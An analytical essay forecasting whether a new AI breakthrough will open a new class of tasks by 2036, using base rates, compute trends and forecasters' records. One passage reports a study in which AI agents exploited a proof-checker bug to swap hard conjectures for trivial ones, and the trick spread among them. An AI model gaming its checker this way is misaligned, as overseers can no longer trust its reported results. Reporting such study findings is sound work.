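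Next, allow three years between a breakthrough and the win. In the record, the classes that opened from 2014 onwards, apart from Go, mostly took between a few months and five years from publication. To open a class by 2036, a breakthrough then has to arrive within about seven years. If breakthroughs arrive at rate λ and each independently has a chance q of opening a class, the successful ones arrive at rate qλ. This has the same effect as shortening the seven years to 7q, so the chance of an opening is

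1 − (T/(T + 7q))ⁿ

If q is 2/3, the seven years shrink to 4.7. For one event since 2010, the chance is then 1 − 16/20.7, or 23%. The table shows how the chance changes with q and the lag.

| Share q that open a class | Lag, years | Two events since 1967 | One since 2010 | Three since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| 2/3 | 5 | 10% | 17% | 43% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 14% | 23% | 54% |
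| 2/3 | 1 | 18% | 27% | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 30% | 66% |

The choice of which breakthroughs to count affects the estimate more than any plausible change in the lag. With the middle values for q and the lag, the estimate ranges from 14% to 54% depending on which breakthroughs are counted, whereas cutting the lag from five years to one adds 8 to 19 points.

The count since 1967 is the weakest of the three, because most of those years passed before the necessary data and chips existed. The other two differ on whether to include human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models meet the definition of a breakthrough used for the earlier cases, but the case for human feedback is weaker. Counting the transformer and reasoning models but not human feedback gives two breakthroughs since 2010. On that count, the chance of another breakthrough in the next ten years is 62%, and the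 chance that one opens a new class of tasks within that period is 40% if q stays at 2/3.

Alexander's list includes only breakthroughs that led to language models, so it leaves out two others: the combination of deep networks with reinforcement learning, which opened Atari games and Go, and TabPFN's training on artificial tables. Adding both to his three gives five events since 2010 and raises the estimate from 54% to 72%. But both opened fairly narrow classes of tasks, and another class the size of Go should come sooner than another the size of general language.

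Counting new classes of tasks instead of breakthroughs gives a misleading answer to the title question. Eleven classes opened between 2011 and 2025, and applying the rule to the ten that followed speech gives a chance of more than 99% that another will open in the next ten years. But the openings weren't independent, since speech and images came from the same advance, and the next class might open without a new breakthrough.

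The calculation also excludes new classes of tasks opened by methods that researchers have already published. For example, robots could learn to handle varied objects in unfamiliar homes through an improved version of current models. Whether that counts depends on how a forecaster words the question. If it does, the three-year lag largely cancels out, because breakthroughs from just before 2026 can open classes early in the decade, while those from its last years will open them after it ends. Three events since 2010 would then give a probability of about 65% instead of 54%.

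### A breakthrough that arrives in about 2036

If we assume a breakthrough in about 2036, the rate and the lag no longer affect the answer, which is q, or about 67%.

This figure rests on only four cases. If every value of q was equally plausible beforehand, three successes in four give q a 90% range of 34% to 92%. The record is therefore consistent with the next breakthrough being very likely to open a class, or being about twice as likely to fail as to succeed.

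Selection also pushes the figure up. Alexander set out to list the discoveries that led to today's models, so his list excludes any that led nowhere. Adding three failures, including capsule networks, to the four cases lowers q to (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 44%. Whether to count the failures depends on when someone makes the forecast. A forecaster should use a share below 44% in the week a promising paper comes out, since most promising papers fail, but can use one nearer to 67% once other groups have confirmed that the method changes what is possible.

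Failures have less effect on the estimated probability that a breakthrough will open a new class of tasks within ten years. Each one lowers the share of breakthroughs that open a class but raises the total number of breakthroughs, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Treating AI as one technology among many gives a much larger reference class. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 measures of progress, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, for discontinuities, the same kind of jump that it measured for AlexNet. One of the largest came from nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released per unit of explosive weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

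Twelve of the 38 measures had at least one jump that was equal to more than a century of progress and clearly outside the earlier trend. The average was 0.001 such jumps per measure per year, or 0.002 for measures that had at least one. Over ten years, those rates give any one measure a 1% or 2% chance of such a jump. These figures may be too high, because AI Impacts chose cases it thought likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that it knows of no compelling reason to expect a higher rate for AI, although it considers the question open.

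Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", equal to 24% of the technologies. The yearly rate depends on the starting date. Counting from the first mention of each technology gives an average wait of 1,055 years for a big jump, or a rate of about 0.001 a year, much like the rate AI Impacts found. But flight and printing have very long histories in which almost nothing happened. Leaving out printing and starting no earlier than 1750 gives an average wait of 88 years, or a rate of about 0.01 a year.

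That is ten times as high, and it applies only to technologies that did have a jump. Sempere assumed that about a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test of AI Impacts, which brought his overall rate back to 0.001 a year. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having such a jump to 30% and the rate, if it has one, to 2% a year. He admits that he had no systematic method for choosing these figures. Together, they give AI about a 5% chance of a big jump in ten years.

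A commenter, drawing on AI Impacts' investigation, pointed out that broad fields such as robotics contain many technologies, so at least one jump in a field is likely even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked his data and found that big jumps were equally common, at 24%, in broad and narrow categories. The objection still matters when there are many measures. If 16 independent measures, one for each broad heading in the task catalogue by Blagec and colleagues, each had a 0.001 chance per year of a century-sized jump, the chance of at least one such jump in ten years would be about 15%.

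These rates are far below the 23% to 54% above, but they count large jumps in performance rather than openings of new classes of tasks. AlexNet opened image recognition with a jump worth no more than about six years of progress. The transformer raised the best English-to-French translation score by less than a point. If an opening required a large jump on a benchmark, almost none of the classes in the record would have opened. The low rates for other technologies are a good reason to doubt that the next opening will come with a jump worth a century of progress, but they are weak evidence against an opening happening at all.

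### What a constant rate assumes

The rule assumes that breakthroughs have arrived at the same average rate throughout the record and will continue to. Alexander's full list fits this assumption badly, because its four events after 1967 all fall in the last sixteen years. At a constant rate, that would happen by chance only about once in 200 times.

The rate may have risen, but the list also omits the reinvention of backpropagation, the convolutional network of 1989 and the LSTM of 1997, all of which later systems needed. Adding them gives seven events since 1967 and a 67% chance of another in ten years, not far below the 77% from counting since 2010. Much of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from recent advances being easier to remember. But the older advances also took much longer to open new tasks. It was more than twenty years before the convolutional network had the data and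 chips it needed, so a three-year lag doesn't fit a list that includes it.

Another assumption is that one arrival makes the next neither more nor less likely. Alexander thinks they are linked. He expects laboratories to keep scaling language models until this stops working and only then turn to other ideas, which would put the next breakthrough at that point. Keeping q fixed also means assuming that the remaining classes are no harder to open than the earlier ones, although several methods that worked elsewhere have not worked for household robots.

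The rule also assumes that a year is the right unit. The study that Karnofsky describes ran the same kind of calculation using researchers' time and computing power instead. In the formula, T/(T + t) is the fraction of the whole period, past and future, that has already passed. If the next ten years contain as much research as the sixteen since 2010, T and t are equal when measured in research, and the chance of another breakthrough rises from 38% to 50% for one past event and from 77% to 88% for three. But if ideas are becoming harder to find, the same amount of research will produce fewer of them, and the estimate should rise by less or even fall.

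## Why the next decade may be faster or slower than the record

Estimates based on the gaps between past breakthroughs assume that new ones will keep arriving at about the same rate. But the resources used for AI research have grown enormously since 2010, and some probably can't keep growing at that pace for another ten years. Researchers also disagree about whether good ideas are running out and how soon AI systems could find new ones themselves.

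### Computing power and researchers

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, estimates the yearly growth in "effective" computing power by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each calculation. The product is 11.25, which the study rounds down to ten. The workforce has also grown quickly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers charity 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026.

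Growth in computing power doesn't by itself suggest that breakthroughs will come much faster, because past breakthroughs haven't arrived in proportion to the amount used. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. If breakthroughs had arrived in proportion, about three quarters of those since 2010 would have come in the last year, but the four on Alexander's list date from 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024.

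Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that each advance is harder to find than the last, but a growing field has more people looking, and the two effects usually cancel out. He expects AI to do better because its workforce is growing at a rate no other science has matched.

But if steady progress depends on growing effort, it will slow when that growth slows. 80,000 Hours expects this to begin around 2029. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, may be able to supply just enough of them to raise world chip production by 20% a year. With chips improving by about 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow by roughly 50% a year, whereas recently it has grown three- to fivefold a year.

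One way to estimate the effect on a forecast is to measure time in tenfold increases in training compute instead of years. At fourfold growth a year, the sixteen years since 2010 contain 9.6 of these increases. The table shows the chance of at least one more breakthrough by 2036, using Sevilla and Erdil's rule with time measured this way.

| Growth in training compute, 2026–2036 | Tenfold increases | One breakthrough since 2010 | Three since 2010 |
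|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered (time measured in years) | – | 38% | 77% |
| Triples every year | 4.8 | 33% | 70% |
| Triples for three years, then grows 50% a year | 2.7 | 22% | 52% |

These figures would be too low if extra researchers or AI assistance made up for the missing chips. Chip supply might also grow faster than expected because, according to 80,000 Hours, trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for many more factories and power plants. But the table shows that a decade with far more computing power than the last could still bring fewer breakthroughs.

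### Chips that are ready for the next method

A new method may spread faster once someone finds it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now built the large clusters of chips, so a laboratory willing to take a risk on a new method in 2030 could train it at full size almost immediately. The record supports him on this point, since most classes of tasks opened within four years of the necessary data and hardware becoming available.

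Software can still hold a method back even when suitable chips exist. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes a language model with 7 billion parameters that mixes attention with recurrent layers. In pretraining, the model was about twice as efficient as a nearly identical transformer. But its reinforcement learning took more computing than the transformer's, because the open-source programs for running models were much less developed for recurrent layers. The settings that kept the calculations accurate slowed them down.

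The developers expected the software to take another three to six months. That is a small delay in a ten-year forecast, but the hybrid still shares many parts with a transformer. Software for a method that shares fewer parts would probably take longer, unless a large company wrote it itself.

### AI systems that do AI research

The rate could change most if AI systems take over much of the research. 80,000 Hours reports that in Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI tools have only about doubled the productivity of programmers at AI companies. If the trend continued, the gain would reach twentyfold in 2028.

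Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding. Suppose coding takes half a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast. A project that took 100 days would then take 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other 50 days would remain. The companies' figures are therefore compatible with research moving well under twice as fast as before. Employees may also overestimate their own productivity.

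METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to 80,000 Hours, this length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. But this speed-up isn't evidence that AI systems have started to accelerate their own development, because 80,000 Hours attributes it to reinforcement learning and it began well before the recent jump in Anthropic's surveys.

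*AI predictions for 2027*, from the annual State of AI Report, forecasts that within a year an autonomous team of AI systems will choose its own research agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. Such a result would be a more direct and much more informative test than a survey, because it would separate the quality of the research from the size of the budget.

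Automated researchers would also need reliable ways to judge their work. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents tried to alert the organisers. Training successor systems on results like these would make them better at exploiting the checker. Mathematics has unusually good checkers, so the problem is likely to be worse in most other fields.

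### Are the easy ideas used up?

Genewein and colleagues cite an economic study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that researchers tend to become less productive as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, the next breakthrough will take far more effort than the transformer did.

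One reply is that AI developers may soon be able to add researchers by running more copies of a program. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months, although part of this growth comes from extra spending. This argument is strong for work that is mostly thinking and programming. It is weaker for research that depends on large training runs or robots, because the extra researchers would have to wait for the same experiments.

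Another argument for a slow decade is that the leading laboratories won't risk replacing language models while the models keep improving, as Alexander expects. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try existing proposals, after which progress will continue from where it left off.

A few months seems optimistic, because researchers made many proposals for using neural networks on tables of data and most failed for more than a decade. But breakthroughs don't have to come from the leading laboratories. AlexNet needed two gaming cards and TabPFN needed eight graphics cards, and investors are now paying for alternatives to language models. Researchers inside the leading laboratories also look for new methods before the old ones fail completely. 80,000 Hours points to 2024, when gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing and reasoning models took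 over. It counts a new source of progress of this kind every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer, about every ten.

### What the brain has and hasn't contributed

People learn from far less experience than current models do, so a better way of learning must be possible. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the billion seconds it takes a person to reach 30. Leading AI models passed that amount of training computation in about 2023. The human genome also limits the brain's built-in learning method to much less than 100 megabytes. On this account, AI developers lack a fairly compact algorithm.

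Researchers have not found the missing idea in neuroscience. Neurons inspired the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, in the late 1950s, but some ideas appeared in machine learning before scientists found them in the brain. The newsletter Transformer recounts that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described a reinforcement learning rule called temporal difference learning in the 1980s, and that scientists realised only years later that the brain's dopamine system uses the same rule. Forecasters waiting for brain research to supply the missing idea may therefore wait a long time.

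For his own estimate, Erdil assumes that developers could find the algorithm by a search taking between 10³⁰ operations, a high estimate of what the field has already used, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on the useful computation in evolution. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be enough, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success is 3 steps out of 15, or 20%. He halves this for uncertainty about the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argues that the chance should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

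The calculation is useful mainly as a reminder that the idea need not come from studying the brain. Its result depends on every tenfold step being equally promising, and nobody has evidence for that. Starting from Erdil's low estimate of 10²⁶ operations would also cut the 20% to 16%.

### If current methods get there first

The debate about speed overlooks the possibility that current methods will keep spreading until few classes of tasks remain for a later breakthrough to open. Genewein and colleagues think today's approach may develop fairly smoothly into human-level AI, with developers adding components rather than replacing the whole approach. Start-ups are looking for alternatives, but Transformer says language models may reach the goal before those alternatives are ready.

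Improvements to current methods could make a future breakthrough less likely to open a new class of tasks, because fewer classes would still be closed. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten classes are closed today and a breakthrough has an independent 10% chance of opening each one. The chance that it opens at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If improved versions of current methods open seven of the ten first, the same breakthrough's chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The remaining three may also be the hardest, which would lower the figure further.

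This is a strong reason to put the chance that a breakthrough arriving in about 2036 opens a new class of tasks below the share of past breakthroughs that did. If the title question is instead read as whether a new class will open within ten years, the effect depends on what counts. Forecasters should raise their estimate if any new class counts, but lower it somewhat if a new breakthrough must open the class.

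However, current methods may not spread that far. METR's trend covers tasks in software, AI research and cybersecurity. If it continues, models will go from completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time to managing month-long ones in 2028. But 80,000 Hours says the best argument against rapid progress is that many jobs consist of long, vaguely defined work that depends on a lot of context. Such work lacks the quick test of success that reinforcement learning needs. Current methods also fall short on robots that handle varied objects in unfamiliar homes. They could therefore become superhuman at mathematics and programming and still fail at large classes of other tasks.

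### The main candidates

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and now runs his own AI company, calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Now that models are so large, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." His dates don't fit the record very well, because chain-of-thought prompting, TabPFN and the first reasoning models all appeared during his age of scaling. He is one of several prominent researchers who have staked their careers on a further breakthrough. Three directions attract most of the attention.

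A **world model** predicts how a situation will change, including what an action will do to it. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, bases his version on a design called JEPA. Most generative models predict raw data, such as every pixel of the next video frame. JEPA turns each scene into a shorter, more abstract description and predicts only the next description, so it can leave out details that don't matter. A robot using a version called V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, founded World Labs to build models of three-dimensional spaces.

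Supporters hope that world models will let robots work in unfamiliar places and let software agents plan long projects by comparing the likely results of each step. So far, the robot's achievement is closer to picking up single objects, which other learned systems could already do. LeCun has also underestimated language models. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily. But describing how a table moves is much easier than moving one, so his argument about robots remains open.

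**Learning after deployment.** A language model's weights stop changing when its developers release it, so it doesn't become more skilled over a year of work for a customer. Continuing to train it can make it lose older abilities as it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Solving this problem could open jobs in which people need months to learn how an organisation works, but a model that keeps good notes and can read very long texts might manage those jobs without a solution. The State of AI Report predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on unfamiliar tasks over a month of working for customers, without any change to its underlying model. Notes alone could achieve that, so it wouldn't prove that anyone had solved catastrophic forgetting.

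**Learning from experience.** Sutton argues that general methods which use more computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. In its purest form, reinforcement learning needs no human examples, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. Applied more widely, it might produce skills and scientific concepts that people don't yet have. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the need for new concepts with a thought experiment. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation.

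A system that learned from sensors and experiments might form such ideas for itself. But chemical reactions and living things take time, so it could not do this at the speed of a computer. Reasoning models already learn partly from their own attempts at problems, so this breakthrough may arrive as a series of extensions to current training rather than a sharp departure from it.

Genewein and colleagues write that predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible". They reserve the term for dramatic changes, such as completely new designs or training procedures, and treat learning after deployment and better world models as an evolution of current methods. The definition of a breakthrough used for the earlier cases is broader and would include either of these if it changed what models can do. Their warning is also about what the next shift will be, and a forecaster can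 estimate how often breakthroughs come without knowing that.

### How reliable have forecasters been?

The State of AI Report has made public predictions since 2018 and graded them a year later. Of the 69 graded, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit raises the success rate to 57%. The 18 predictions labelled as research did slightly better, with 10 hits and 3 partly right.

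In 2020, the State of AI Report correctly predicted that attention-based networks would spread from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. The report's own *The Calls We Got Right* describes this prediction as probably its most important success.

The grading is sometimes generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small hybrid network would match the ImageNet record with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this prediction as correct even though the network it cited scored 89.53%, short of the record 90.88%, and had about a fifth as many parameters. The predictions also cover only one year and don't include probabilities, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast a decade.

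Longer forecasts have often relied on asking experts how far their field has come. Erdil recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how much progress towards human-level ability they had seen in 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He expects many new abilities to emerge suddenly over the next decade.

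Even close observers have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, as the Olympiad forecasts showed. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours guide forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 97% by September 2026, although corrections to the test may have raised the scores.

But these examples come mostly from people arguing that forecasters underestimate AI, and other forecasts have been too optimistic. In the 1950s, the New York Times predicted that descendants of the perceptron would walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. In 2018, the State of AI Report wrongly predicted that the first drug discovered by machine learning would succeed in trials within a year. Its cautious 2019 forecast about self-driving cars was right. Forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic mainly about tasks done entirely on a computer, so those errors give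 little reason to expect a surprise in robotics.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet about the next paradigm. They bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 (Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*). Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet that it would not. The bet was already public when Potts interviewed Rush in October 2022 (*Podcast episode*). Rush had written a popular guide to the transformer soon after it appeared, but he told Potts that he could not have foreseen how important it would become outside translation.

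In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave Frankle's side a 64% chance of winning. On a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% in November 2025. The two groups probably disagree more about what counts as transformer-like than about the technology. One Manifold trader reported that Rush thinks a model made of many specialised transformers would count, but nobody clearly answered another trader's question about hybrids with recurrent layers.

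Hybrids have become a serious complication. Li and Merrill (2026) note in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that hybrids can outperform pure transformers, and several companies, including Nvidia and IBM, have released them. The leading American laboratories don't publish their designs, but in March 2026 Interconnects put the chance that at least one of the three leading models was a hybrid at about even, which it called a total guess. If that guess is right and the judges are equally likely to accept or reject a hybrid, Rush would have about a 25% chance of winning without any dramatic new invention.

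Frankle could win even if there has been a breakthrough since 2022, because the wager is only about the design of the network. In that period, new ways of prompting and training transformers opened competition mathematics to AI.
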